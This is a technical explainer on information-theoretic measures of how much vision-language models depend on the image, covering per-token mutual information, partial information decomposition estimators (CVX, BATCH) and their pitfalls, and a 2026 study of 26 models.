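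p(y|v,l) = Π p(y_t|v,l,y_<t)

The average prediction p̄(y|l) from the previous section splits up in the same way. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log-ratio of the two predictions for the whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Averaging over images and over the model's answers gives

I(Y;V|L) = Σ I(Y_t;V|L,Y_<t)

Each term measures how much information the image adds about the next token, given the question and the answer so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a term is at most 15.6 bits. The sum can grow with the length of the answer, so it has no fixed maximum, whereas a four-option question has a maximum of 2 bits.

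For token t, p̄ is still an average over images, but images that make the earlier tokens more likely get more weight. After "a man, likely a chef, standing in a", most of the weight falls on pictures of kitchens. The word "kitchen" is then likely even without the actual image, so its term is small.

### Scoring one fixed answer twice

In practice the measurement takes two runs of the frozen model:

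1. Take one answer, usually the one the model gave with the image.
2. Run the model over that answer with the image, and record the probabilities at each position.
3. Run it again with the image removed, blanked or blurred, keeping the question and the answer the same.
4. Compare the two predictions at each position.

Suppose the model describes a photograph as "A red car in front of the house". The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

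| Token | With image | Without image | Log-ratio (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| red | 0.60 | 0.03 | 4.32 |
| car | 0.90 | 0.15 | 2.58 |
| in | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| front | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| of | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| house | 0.60 | 0.15 | 2.00 |

The image makes "red" 20 times as likely, which is 4.32 bits. It doesn't make "of" more likely, because grammar already makes "of" almost certain after "in front", and it doesn't help predict "the" either. The log-ratios add up to 10.9 bits, so the image makes the whole caption 1,920 times as likely.

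*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) defines its "visual information gain" in this way, as the log-ratio of the model's perplexities on one fixed answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the gain is the average of the last column instead of the sum. The study uses this score to find training examples in which the image matters, and it takes the fixed answer from the training data. The score therefore measures how much the image helps the model predict that answer, which may differ from the one the model would have given.

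### Log-ratio, divergence or entropy

The log-ratio measures only the token in the answer. The Kullback-Leibler divergence covers the whole vocabulary and equals the log-ratio averaged over the tokens the model might have written with the image. A third option subtracts the entropy of the prediction with the image from the entropy without it.

The entropy difference can miss a large effect. A model asked the colour of a banana without seeing it might give "yellow" a probability of 0.90, "green" 0.05 and everything else 0.05. With a picture of an unripe banana, the probabilities of "yellow" and "green" might swap. The model is equally certain both times, so the entropy difference is zero, but the divergence is 3.54 bits. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) prefers the divergence for this reason and because the entropy difference can be negative when the picture makes the model less certain.

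Luo, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *VIG*, nevertheless use the entropy difference and equate it with each token's conditional mutual information. They argue that it can't be negative in theory, and attribute the negative values they found on fewer than 1 per cent of tokens to imperfect models, unfamiliar inputs and rounding. But the theorem they rely on applies to the average over images. In the ticket-and-gate example, seeing an open gate raises the uncertainty from 0.811 bits to 1 bit, so the difference for that picture is −0.189 bits even with perfect probabilities. Averaged over both pictures, the entropy difference and the divergence are both 0.311 bits.

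This agreement holds only when the comparison prediction is p̄. With a blank image, the divergence is too high on average, as it is for multiple choice, while the entropy difference can be too high or too low.

Some studies estimate the divergence from the generated token alone, which avoids storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. *PEAR* (2026) takes the ratio r of the token's probability without the image to its probability with it, and applies a standard low-variance estimator, r − 1 − ln r. The estimate is never negative and equals the true divergence on average, but a single value can be misleading. For example, the score is about 2 nats when the image makes the token 20 times as likely, but about 16 nats when it makes the token one-twentieth as likely.

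### A few tokens carry most of the dependence

In long reasoning, most tokens, like "of the", depend little on the image. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on the problems in the MathVerse benchmark that depend most on their diagrams. For every token the model wrote, they computed the divergence between its predictions with the real image and with a perturbed one. The number of tokens fell roughly exponentially as the divergence rose, and the tokens with high divergence were mostly numbers, geometric terms and logical operators. When the divergence was averaged over each response, the mean across responses was only 0.09.

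*Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) measured this concentration in responses to a set of geometry problems. The highest-scoring 3 per cent of tokens in each response, rounding up, held 74.1 per cent of the total score. They made up 33,180 of the 1,050,423 reasoning tokens. The scores came from a low-variance estimator, and noise in such estimates makes them look somewhat more concentrated than the true divergences.

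Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning, with their score as part of the reward. They then took 70,754 sentences from its answers to the WeMath benchmark and sorted them by type. Sentences that refer to the image averaged 0.153 nats (0.22 bits) per token, remarks about the reasoning itself averaged 0.106 nats, and algebra averaged 0.065 nats (0.09 bits). One sentence, "Path A: The label says 160m", scored 1.16 nats. Another, "Divide both sides by 2", scored 0.01 nats even though the answer depended on it.

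They also deleted sentences from a model's finished reasoning and had it answer again from the remaining sentences, with the image still available. The table gives accuracy with half of the sentences deleted. The second model had learned only from rewards for correct answers and format.

| Sentences deleted | Model trained on the score (%) | Model trained without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring half | 72.36 | 80.00 |
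| Random half | 77.41 | 79.48 |
| Highest-scoring half | 80.75 | 75.92 |

In the first model, deleting the sentences that depended least on the image affected the answer most. Luo and colleagues explain that these sentences were largely calculations, whereas the model could read a deleted value off the image again. Low-scoring sentences were also somewhat longer, so deleting them removed more text. In the second model, the order was reversed. The score therefore doesn't measure a sentence's importance to the answer. It doesn't measure accuracy either, since a confident misreading of the image can score as high as a correct reading.

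### Does image dependence fall over a long answer?

Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, reported early evidence that it does. Their prompt-dependency measure is the distance between the next-token predictions with and without the image. They mainly used the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no token in common:

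H(p,q) = √[ ½ Σ (√p(y) − √q(y))² ]

Unlike the divergence, this distance isn't in bits, and its values don't add up to the information in the whole answer.

They had LLaVA, an open model of that time, caption photographs from the COCO collection. The distance shrank as the captions grew, at a fitted rate of 0.016 per token, halving every 43 tokens. For 5,000 captions, they also took the token that the model ranked first with the image and checked its rank without the image. After about 30 tokens, the average rank was close to 1, so the image rarely changed which token ranked first.

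Captions also mentioned more objects that weren't in the picture as they went on. Favero and colleagues tested whether the two trends were connected by changing how the model chose tokens, giving more weight to the image's influence later in the caption. In the smaller LLaVA model, the share of mentioned objects that weren't there fell from 8.1 to 5.9 per cent. But high image dependence at every token is a poor goal, because stronger corrections made captions leave out obvious things. The caption for a picture of a man with a dog on a leash omitted the man, whom the earlier words already made likely.

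More recent open models show the same decline. In *Look Again, Think Slowly*, Jian, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the Hellinger distance in reasoning models on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, and found that it dropped sharply as the text grew. Attention to the image fell to 20 to 30 per cent of its starting level after roughly 300 tokens. OpenVLThinker-7B, which adds reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-VL, relied on the image less than Qwen2.5-VL did. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) removed the image at successive stages of reasoning by the much larger QVQ-72B-Preview and found that the model depended on the image less by the midpoint.

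The evidence for 2026 models is less direct. Luo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.569 between the length of an answer's reasoning and its average score per token. This compares long answers with short ones and doesn't track the decline within an answer. Also, if two answers take the same number of bits from the image, the longer one automatically has a lower average. *Remember-R1*, a training method published in August 2026, still treats fading reliance on the image as an unsolved problem.

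A model with a low average may also still need the image after it has started writing. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) removed the image's tokens partway through the model's layers. Removing them in early layers harmed longer outputs much more than single-token answers, and captioning got much worse in every model tested. The study attributes this to the model using the image again at each step.

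### Once the picture is in words

The decline has an innocent explanation in many cases. Suppose a picture shows a red or a green traffic light with even odds, and the model writes "The light is red, so the cars must stop." Let D be the colour word and A the final verdict, "stop" or "go". By the chain rule,

I(D,A;V|L) = I(D;V|L) + I(A;V|L,D) = 1 + 0

The whole bit goes to the colour word and none to the verdict, because anyone who has read "red" can predict "stop" without the picture. Yet the verdict depends entirely on the picture, since I(A;V|L) is 1 bit. If the model had written "The cars must stop, because the light is red", the whole bit would have gone to the verdict instead. The total is the same in both orders, but each token's share depends on the tokens before it.

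The difference between the two measures of the verdict is

I(A;V|L) − I(A;V|L,D) = I(A;D|L) − I(A;D|L,V)

The right-hand side is large when the description predicts the verdict but adds little for someone who can see the picture. In the decomposition, with the picture and the description as the two sources, it equals redundancy minus synergy. The two-run measurement gives only I(A;V|L,D), because it removes the picture and leaves the description in place.

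Halder, Zhang and Dutta prove a counterpart for text-only reasoning in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026). If earlier steps already contain everything relevant in a step, that step has no unique information about the final answer and no synergy with the earlier steps.

To measure I(A;V|L) itself, researchers have to let the reasoning change along with the image:

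p(a|v,l) = Σ p(d|v,l) p(a|v,l,d)

The sum covers every text the model might write before its verdict, so in practice they have the model reason from scratch many times for each image and count the final answers. This brings back the extra computation and the bias of repeated sampling, but the verdicts at least come from a short list.

A falling score can therefore mean either that the model has written down everything it needs or that it has stopped checking the image when it should. There is some evidence for each explanation. When Luo and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring sentences and removed the image, accuracy dropped by only 1.67 points, so the remaining text must have held most of what the model needed. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work that describes such passages as "visual thoughts", which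 carry image content to later reasoning. However, *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) showed models the image again at regular intervals and improved results by about 1.5 per cent over ordinary reasoning. The gain is small, but the text had apparently left out something useful.

### Usable information

Shannon's measures assume an observer who can make use of any statistical pattern, however hard it is to compute. Xu and colleagues, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), point to encrypted messages. These have high mutual information with the sender's plans but are useless to an opponent who can't decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a class of predictors, F:

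H_F(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y|x) that any f in F achieves

I_F(X→Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y|X)

For H_F(Y), the predictors receive no input. If F contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If F is limited, usable information is only what the predictors in F can extract. Decrypting the message therefore raises its usable information about the plans, even though no processing of the message alone can raise its Shannon information about them.

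Rearranging the patches of a photograph by a known rule destroys no Shannon information, because a computer can undo it, but a vision-language model may get much less from the result. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) uses shuffled patches to split what a model extracts into "layout" and "global" information. Layout information is the increase in loss on the accompanying text when the shuffled image replaces the real one. Global information, such as overall colour, is the further increase when a uniform image replaces the shuffled one. In a model without a separate image encoder, trained on 40 billion tokens, the two came to 0.06 and 0.04 nats. The model's loss had fallen by 0.83 nats since the first billion tokens, so nearly all of the improvement came from language.

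Usable information is the better fit when Y is the correct answer or a reference caption and the goal is to measure how much a particular model gets out of the image. If F contains only the frozen model, with and without the image, conditional usable information equals the average log-ratio from the caption table, summed over tokens. The result is specific to that model and to the chosen replacement for the image, and it can be negative. Xu and colleagues rule out negative averages by requiring F to include predictors that ignore the input, but a single model doesn't meet that requirement. For individual examples, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that a negative value means the model does better without the input.

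Shannon information remains appropriate when Y is the model's own answer and researchers want to measure how much it varies with the image. The model's probabilities are then the true distribution of Y, and no separate predictor is needed. The difference between Shannon and usable information matters again when researchers train a second network to read answers from hidden states. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can hold a lot of Shannon information about a target but little usable information if it encodes the target in a highly nonlinear form.

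Usable information also offers one explanation for why describing a picture can help a model that can already see it. A description written from the picture and the question contains no Shannon information about the correct answer beyond what they already provide. But the text "the side is 5 cm" may be easier for a model to use than the same fact in pixels, in which case the description increases the model's usable information.

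## Estimating redundancy, unique information and synergy

Removing the image measures only the sum U_V + S, whether the answer is an option letter or a long caption. Separating U_V from S requires defining one of the four parts and finding a way to calculate it for inputs as complex as images. Liang and colleagues adopted an existing definition and built two estimators for it, CVX and BATCH, which later studies of vision-language models reuse.

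### The definition of Bertschinger and colleagues

Bertschinger and colleagues assume that redundancy and unique information depend only on how each input on its own relates to the answer. Under this assumption, R, U_V and U_L can be calculated from one table pairing images with answers and another pairing texts with answers, without knowing which image came with which text. Only synergy depends on how the images and texts are paired.

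Let P be the true joint distribution of V, L and Y. Now consider every joint distribution Q that keeps the image-answer pairs and the text-answer pairs exactly as they are in P. I(V;Y) and I(L;Y) are the same under every Q, but the total information I_Q(V,L;Y) varies. Synergy is the true total minus the smallest total that any Q allows:

S = I(V,L;Y) − min I_Q(V,L;Y)

Write I_Q for this minimum from here on. It equals R + U_V + U_L, so the other parts follow from the identities:

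U_V = I_Q − I(L;Y)

U_L = I_Q − I(V;Y)

R = I(V;Y) + I(L;Y) − I_Q

With exclusive-or, neither input alone provides any information about the answer. A Q in which all three variables are independent therefore preserves the joint distribution of each input with the answer. I_Q is zero under this Q, so the whole bit of information that the two inputs together provide about the answer is synergy.

In the ticket-and-gate example of AND, the gate and the ticket are independent. In an alternative world, the gate is open exactly when the traveller has a ticket, which happens half the time, and the traveller boards on half of those occasions. The relationship between the gate and boarding is unchanged, since a closed gate still means "no" and an open gate still leaves even odds. The same is true of the ticket. But the second fact now adds nothing to the first, so the total information falls from 0.811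 to 0.311 bits. It can't fall further, because two inputs together never carry less information than one of them alone. I_Q is therefore 0.311, which gives S = 0.5 and R = 0.311.

This result depends on the assumption that unique information is determined by the pairs alone. The gate has no unique information in the imagined world, and the pairs are the same in both worlds, so under the assumption it has none in the original world either. Anyone who thinks that R should be zero for AND therefore has to reject the assumption. By the same reasoning, any decomposition that accepts the assumption and has no negative parts must assign at most as much unique information as this one, and at least as much redundancy and synergy.

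### I_min and two separate bits

Williams and Beer had proposed a different rule, I_min. For each answer y, it asks how much each input says about that answer, takes the smaller amount, and averages over the answers:

R = Σ p(y) min[ D( p(v|y) ‖ p(v) ), D( p(l|y) ‖ p(l) ) ]

I_min overstates redundancy when the image supplies one bit of the answer and the text supplies the other. For each of the four answers, each input provides 1 bit of information, so the smaller amount is always 1 and R is 1 bit. The identities then give no unique information and 1 bit of synergy, even though the two bits are different facts. Griffith and Ho explain that I_min measures only how much information the inputs provide about the answer, not whether they provide the same information.

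Bertschinger's rule gives the intuitive result that each input has 1 bit of unique information. The answer is the pair of bits, so it determines both the image and the text. P is therefore the only possible Q with the same image-answer and text-answer distributions, which makes I_Q 2 bits and both S and R zero. The table also includes the case from the first section in which both inputs carry the same bit and a further bit is an exclusive-or.

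| Case | Rule | R | U_V | U_L | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bits | I_min | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate bits | Bertschinger | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same bit plus exclusive-or | I_min | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same bit plus exclusive-or | Bertschinger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

I_min gives both cases the same decomposition. If a model took one fact from the picture and an unrelated fact from the question, the information would be partly redundant and partly synergistic under I_min.

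### What remains in dispute

A drawback of Bertschinger's rule is that removing detail from the answer can increase redundancy. This violates target monotonicity, a property that Griffith and Ho list. If the answer is a pair of independent bits, redundancy is zero, but if it records only whether both bits are 1 (the AND case), redundancy rises to 0.311 bits. Redundancy can therefore depend on the answer format, so a yes/no test may show redundancy where a test that requires both facts shows none.

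Alternative measures have problems too. One candidate that Griffith and Ho examine counts information as redundant only if it can be computed with certainty from either input alone. Suppose the image always determines a yes/no answer, and the text matches that answer in all but one case in a thousand. The text then carries 0.99 bits about the answer that the image also carries, but this candidate gives a redundancy of zero. They loosen the condition in a second candidate, which gives 0.99 bits here but a synergy of about −0.25 bits in another example.

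In 2014 they left open whether any measure could satisfy every property researchers had proposed, and called some of those properties debatable. A published value of R or S therefore depends on the definition used. The estimators below all use Bertschinger's definition.

### CVX, for short lists of values

Every Q has the same H(Y), so the Q with the smallest total information also has the largest H_Q(Y|V,L). When V, L and Y each take finitely many values, Q is a three-dimensional table of probabilities. Summing its entries over all texts must give the image-answer table, and summing them over all images must give the text-answer table. These constraints are linear and conditional entropy is concave in Q, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

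Bertschinger and colleagues had nevertheless found it numerically difficult to solve with a general-purpose routine. CVX rewrites the entropy, for K possible answers, as

H_Q(Y|V,L) = log₂ K − D( Q ‖ Q̃ ), where Q̃(v,l,y) = Q(v,l)/K

Standard software for convex programmes can minimise this divergence. Liang and colleagues report that it copes with about 100 values per variable.

Images and questions have far more possible values than that, so CVX first sorts them into groups. For visual question answering, Liang and colleagues ran the images through one pretrained network and the questions through another, sorted each set of outputs into 20 clusters, and replaced every input with its cluster number. This discards information, since 20 image clusters may separate streets from kitchens but not red traffic lights from green ones.

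Using more clusters keeps more detail but leaves fewer examples in each cell of the table, which makes information estimates unreliable. Liang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of bins should be the cube root of the number of examples, so 20 bins would require 8,000 examples.

### BATCH, for continuous inputs

BATCH avoids the clusters. It still needs a short list of answers, but V and L can be long vectors of continuous numbers. It works as follows:

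1. Train a classifier to predict the answer from the image, another to predict it from the text, and a third to predict it from both, then freeze all three. In studies of a vision-language model, the model's own probabilities, with one input masked or with both present, take the place of the classifiers.
2. Draw a batch of m examples. Two small networks, f_V and f_L, turn each image and each text into a vector for every possible answer.
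3. For each answer y, build an m × m similarity matrix with entries A_y(i,j) = exp( f_V(v_i,y) · f_L(l_j,y) ). A large entry means that image i, text j and answer y often occur together under Q.
4. Rescale the matrices until row i for answer y adds up to p(y|v_i)/m and column j adds up to p(y|l_j)/m. Q then keeps the required pairs.
5. Calculate the total information under this Q, adjust the two networks by gradient descent to reduce it, and move on to the next batch.

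The rescaling in step 4 is Sinkhorn's algorithm, which alternately scales the rows and the columns until both have the required sums. For example, in a batch of two, the rows for "yes" might need to add up to 0.4 and 0.1 and the columns to 0.3 and 0.2. If all four entries start at 1, scaling the rows gives 0.2 and 0.2 in the first row and 0.05 and 0.05 in the second. Each column now adds up to 0.25. Multiplying the first column by 1.2 and the second by 0.8 gives 0.24 and 0.16 in the first row and 0.06 and 0.04 in the second. The rows still add up correctly, so the algorithm can stop. With unequal starting entries, it usually needs many rounds. Every step is differentiable, so the gradient can pass through the rescaling to the networks.

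The 2023 study used three-layer networks with a hidden size of 32 and batches of 256 examples. Xiu and colleagues kept nearly the same settings. After training, the four formulas above turn I_Q and the three ordinary mutual informations into R, U_V, U_L and S.

### How errors spread through the formulas

BATCH lacks the guarantee that CVX has. Gradient descent may stop short of the minimum, small networks may be unable to represent the best Q, and a batch may lack the texts that the best Q would pair with a given image. If the estimate of I_Q is 0.1 bits too high, synergy and redundancy both come out 0.1 bits too low, and each unique part comes out 0.1 bits too high. These four errors cancel in the sum, so checking that the parts add up to I(V,L;Y) can't reveal them.

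A weak third classifier lowers the estimate of I(V,L;Y), which enters only the formula for synergy, so S is too low and the other parts don't change. Liang and colleagues recommend trying stronger classifiers until S stops rising. A study of a frozen model avoids this problem when Y is the model's own answer, because it needs no third classifier.

Masking is a more serious problem because R, U_V and U_L come entirely from predictions based on the image alone or the text alone. The model's normal behaviour, with both present, affects only S. If masking makes a model behave oddly, the error directly affects R, U_V and U_L.

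Masked predictions may also contradict each other. In a real joint distribution, p(y|v) averaged over images and p(y|l) averaged over texts both equal the overall frequency of answer y. A masked model's predictions may not meet this condition. For example, the model might answer A 25 per cent of the time without the text and 60 per cent without the image. No Q can then match both the image-answer and text-answer distributions, and the result of Sinkhorn's algorithm depends on whether it stops after a row step or a column step.

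Synergy may even be negative. The proof that it can't be assumes that P is one of the permitted Qs, which is false if the masked predictions don't come from P. For example, if the answers carry 1.5 bits about the text when the image is masked, but only 1 bit about the image and text together when both are present, S is at most −0.5.

Could researchers skip the run with both inputs and infer synergy from simpler data? Liang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data*, derive limits on S from three sets of pairs: images with answers, texts with answers, and images with texts. One lower limit is

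S ≥ R − I(V;L) + min I_r(V;L|Y)

where r ranges over the joint distributions that match all three sets. The upper limit uses the largest total information that any such r allows. With exclusive-or, any two of the three variables are independent, so the pairs look the same as if all three were unrelated. The limits are then 0 and 1 bit, which is no help at all.

A second lower limit on synergy uses disagreement between classifiers that each receive only one input. This disagreement has to come from unique information or synergy, and separating the two requires an estimate of the unique information. On a medical data set, the disagreement was 0.13 and the estimated synergy was 0.01 bits, while on a sarcasm data set they were 0.12 and 0.44 bits.

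### A misprint in the formula for redundancy

The appendices of Liang and colleagues and of Xiu and colleagues print R = I_Q(V,L;Y) instead of the formula above. But I_Q contains the unique parts as well as the redundancy, so with the printed version the four parts add up to I(V,L;Y) + U_V + U_L. For two separate bits, R would be 2 and the sum would be 4, twice the information the inputs carry.

The published numbers don't seem to come from the printed formula. I_Q is never smaller than either unique part, yet both papers report cases with zero redundancy and substantial unique information. The misprint matters mainly to people writing new code from the appendix. The usual tests on OR, AND and exclusive-or wouldn't reveal the mistake, because none of these cases has unique information and I_Q equals R in all three.

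### Tests on artificial data

Those three cases were the first test of CVX and BATCH, and both recovered the exact values to two decimals. OR has the same decomposition as AND.

For a harder test, Liang and colleagues generated hidden vectors of 50 numbers, one shared by both inputs and one private to each. They mixed these into two inputs of 100 numbers each and computed a noisy yes/no label from chosen hidden vectors. The table gives the results for three of their ten data sets, in bits, with the reference values they call the truth.

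| Label depends on | Source of the values | R | Unique to first input | Unique to second input | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vector | CVX | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| | BATCH | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| | Reference | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First private vector | CVX | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.05 |
| | BATCH | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| | Reference | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Both private vectors | CVX | 0.07 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
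| | BATCH | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| | Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |

Both estimators identify the largest part correctly every time, but their totals are only about a third to just over half of the reference. The reference is doubtful, too. Liang and colleagues derived it from the accuracy of the best model they trained, using the upper limit I(V,L;Y) ≤ H(Y) + log₂(accuracy). At 75 per cent accuracy on a balanced yes/no label, the limit is 0.585 bits.

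If 75 per cent is the highest accuracy any model can reach, the true value must be lower. At that accuracy, a model that is equally unsure about every example has 0.19 bits. One that is certain about half of the examples and guesses on the rest has 0.5 bits, the maximum. The totals of about 0.2 bits from CVX and 0.3 from BATCH are both plausible, so the comparison with the reference doesn't show that either is too low.

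The split in the last data set is also open to question, because the reference assigns all the information to the part that the designers had in mind, which needn't be the exact decomposition. BATCH assigns 0.11 of its 0.30 bits to redundancy, although the label depends on two independent vectors. Independence doesn't rule out redundancy, since AND also depends on two independent facts and has redundancy under the same definition.

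CVX makes a clearer error on a mixed data set whose label depends on the shared vector and one private vector. The data set contains no synergy by design, and BATCH estimates none, but CVX estimates 0.05 bits out of a total of 0.12. Liang and colleagues warn that spurious information can make up a large part of the total when the total is small.

Another of their experiments shows why the choice of V and L matters. They took points from two overlapping clouds in a plane and used each point's two coordinates to predict which cloud it came from. With horizontal and vertical coordinates, redundancy and synergy were largest when the line between the clouds ran at 45 degrees. When the same points were described by an angle and a signed distance, redundancy was zero, although the total information didn't change. Each new coordinate mixed the old ones. Attention in a vision-language model also mixes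 the inputs, so a word's vector from a middle layer may already contain information from the picture. A decomposition at that layer therefore has different sources from one based on the vectors that enter the model.

### Tests on real questions and human judgement

Liang and colleagues also applied both estimators to VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs, and CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes. Y is the correct answer here, so the results describe the questions and not a model.

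| Data | Estimator | R | Unique to first input | Unique to second input | S | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | CVX | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0 | 4.92 | 6.58 |
| VQA 2.0 | BATCH | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| CLEVR | CVX | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0 | 5.16 | 6.19 |
| CLEVR | BATCH | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Synergy is the largest part in every row, but the CVX estimate of it is 31 times the BATCH estimate on VQA 2.0 and 172 times on CLEVR. Liang and colleagues write that they kept only questions with the answer "yes" or "no", which limits the total to 1 bit. The CVX values exceed this limit, and a total of 6.58 bits would require at least 96 different answers. Either the filter didn't apply to these results, or the estimates are wrong.

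Liang and colleagues attribute the differences to information lost in clustering and in learning features, and advise using the values only to compare the parts within a data set. But even the proportions depend on the estimator. On VQA 2.0, synergy makes up 75 per cent of the total with CVX and 33 per cent with BATCH.

Nobody knows the true decomposition of such data, so Liang and colleagues compared their estimates with human ratings. They had three annotators rate the redundancy, uniqueness and synergy of sample items from 0 to 5, then rescaled the ratings to have the same sum as the estimates, so only the proportions of the estimates can be checked, not their size. The largest part was the same in the ratings and the estimates on four of six data sets. On the other two, which concern humour and sarcasm in videos, the annotators barely agreed with one another about synergy or about what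 the language alone conveyed, with agreement scores from −0.14 to −0.03, where zero is what chance would produce.

*When Does Text Inform?* (Andrews and Mengaldo, 2026) calls this kind of validation circular because it compares an estimate of an unknown quantity with people's intuitions about the same quantity. This is a fair objection to the ratings, but it applies less to another test in the 2023 study, which compared the estimates with something observable.

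Liang and colleagues trained a range of models, took each model's predictions as Y, and measured how much accuracy fell when one input was missing. The fall had a correlation of 0.8 with the missing input's unique information. Some models lost accuracy even though this unique information was low. Among models where it was at most 0.05, the fall had a correlation of 0.73 with synergy and 0.01 with redundancy. This is expected if the loss from removing an input is its unique information plus synergy, while redundancy protects against the loss. These results support using the estimates to rank models, but they are little evidence that the values in bits are accurate.

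### Benchmarks with controlled information

Andrews and Mengaldo built a test in which they control which inputs are informative. A forecaster must predict the next value of a signal that follows a sine wave but is flat about 30 per cent of the time. The forecaster can't tell from past values when the signal is about to drop to its flat level, so a text that correctly predicts the drop is valuable. Each point comes with a correct, an incorrect and an irrelevant text. About 70 per cent of the incorrect texts state the opposite of what happens, and a forecaster could learn to reverse them, so incorrect texts should rank below the correct ones but above the irrelevant ones.

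All six measures in the test ranked correct texts highest. Four also ranked incorrect texts above irrelevant ones. The other two, partial information decomposition and a nearest-neighbour method called KSG, gave incorrect and irrelevant texts nearly the same value.

The decomposition's low score may not be an estimation error. Andrews and Mengaldo used the text's unique information as its score, whereas the nearest-neighbour method and three of the others estimate what the text adds once the signal is known, which is unique information plus synergy. If a reversed text is useful mainly in combination with the signal, its value counts as synergy, and a low score for unique information would be correct. This explanation does not apply to the nearest-neighbour method, because its estimate includes synergy.

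The benchmark tests rankings, not exact values, because Andrews and Mengaldo know which texts are informative but can't calculate how many bits of information remain after a language model turns the texts into vectors. They add that an earlier benchmark with exactly known mutual information covers only pairs of numerical variables. Their own test uses text and time series, so it is indirect evidence about images.

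Its results on high-dimensional inputs are still relevant. The nearest-neighbour method becomes unreliable when the number of dimensions exceeds roughly √(N/2) for N examples. With 1,279 examples, the limit is about 25 dimensions. Estimates turned negative near that limit, so Andrews and Mengaldo compressed the text to 16 dimensions. By the same rule, 4,000 dimensions, a typical size for vectors inside a large language model, would require about 32 million examples. Methods based on neural networks, such as BATCH, don't have this limit, but they need careful training and a strong enough signal to learn from.

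Small effects are hard to measure with any of these methods. Andrews and Mengaldo point out that subtracting one estimate from another generally doesn't cancel their errors, and the remaining error can be larger than the quantity being measured. BATCH obtains all four parts by subtraction, so its values of 0.01 to 0.03 bits for CLEVR could be entirely error, while a synergy of 1 bit on a four-option test is much less likely to be.

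Both estimators also return one set of values for a whole collection of questions. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) calls measuring these values for individual examples an open problem and proposes a method for doing so. It also notes that other extensions of the decomposition to continuous data cover only low-dimensional or Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions.

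## The 2026 study of 26 vision-language models

Xiu and colleagues used BATCH to decompose the answers of 26 frozen models in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They conclude that some model families answer mainly by combining image and text while others rely more on the text, and that each family's pattern is consistent across tests. How well the results support these conclusions depends largely on how the models behave when the image or the text is missing.

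### The pipeline

Each prompt contains a question, its answer options and an instruction to reply with only the letter of the correct option. The calculation has six steps:

1. Average the vectors of all image tokens into one vector, V, and the vectors of all text tokens into another, L.
2. Run the model three times: with both inputs, with noise in place of every text vector, and with noise in place of every image vector.
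3. After each run, compute the probability of each option, adjust it for the option's length in tokens, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. If the options' scores added up to less than 0.3 before the rescaling, replace the prediction with an even split.
5. Average the predictions over all questions to estimate P(Y), the overall frequency of each answer.
6. Pass V, L and the three sets of predictions to BATCH, which estimates R, U_V, U_L and S.

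Step 2 uses the calibrated noise described earlier. Xiu and colleagues draw this noise from a normal distribution fitted to the masked input's embeddings across the whole data set.

Step 5 averages the model's probabilities because counting only its top choices can underestimate H(Y). Suppose a model gives all four letters a probability of 0.25 on every question. If ties went to the first option, counting would record A every time and give an H(Y) of zero, even though the model is as uncertain as it can be. Averaging the probabilities gives the correct value of 2 bits.

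BATCH has to train its two small networks before it can estimate anything, so Xiu and colleagues split each benchmark at random, using three quarters of the questions for training and the rest for the estimate. They train for eight passes in batches of 256 questions, which comes to about 50 updates on the smallest benchmark and about 100 on the largest. None of the six steps uses the correct answers.

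### Models and benchmarks

The models range from 0.5 to 90 billion parameters and come from 11 open families: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3, InternVL2.5, InternVL3, Llama-3.2-Vision, Cambrian-1, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Fuyu. The newest date from 2025. Xiu and colleagues compared the finished models, followed two of them through training, and decomposed the provisional answers that several of them form at each layer.

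They used four multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Options | Questions for training BATCH | Questions for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | General visual reasoning | 2–4 | 3,246 | 1,083 |
| POPE | Whether an object is in the photograph | 2 | 2,250 | 750 |
| Reefknot | Relations between objects | 4 | 1,612 | 538 |
| PMC-VQA | Medical images | 4 | 1,500 | 500 |

POPE and Reefknot are tests of hallucination, in which a model describes things that the image doesn't show.

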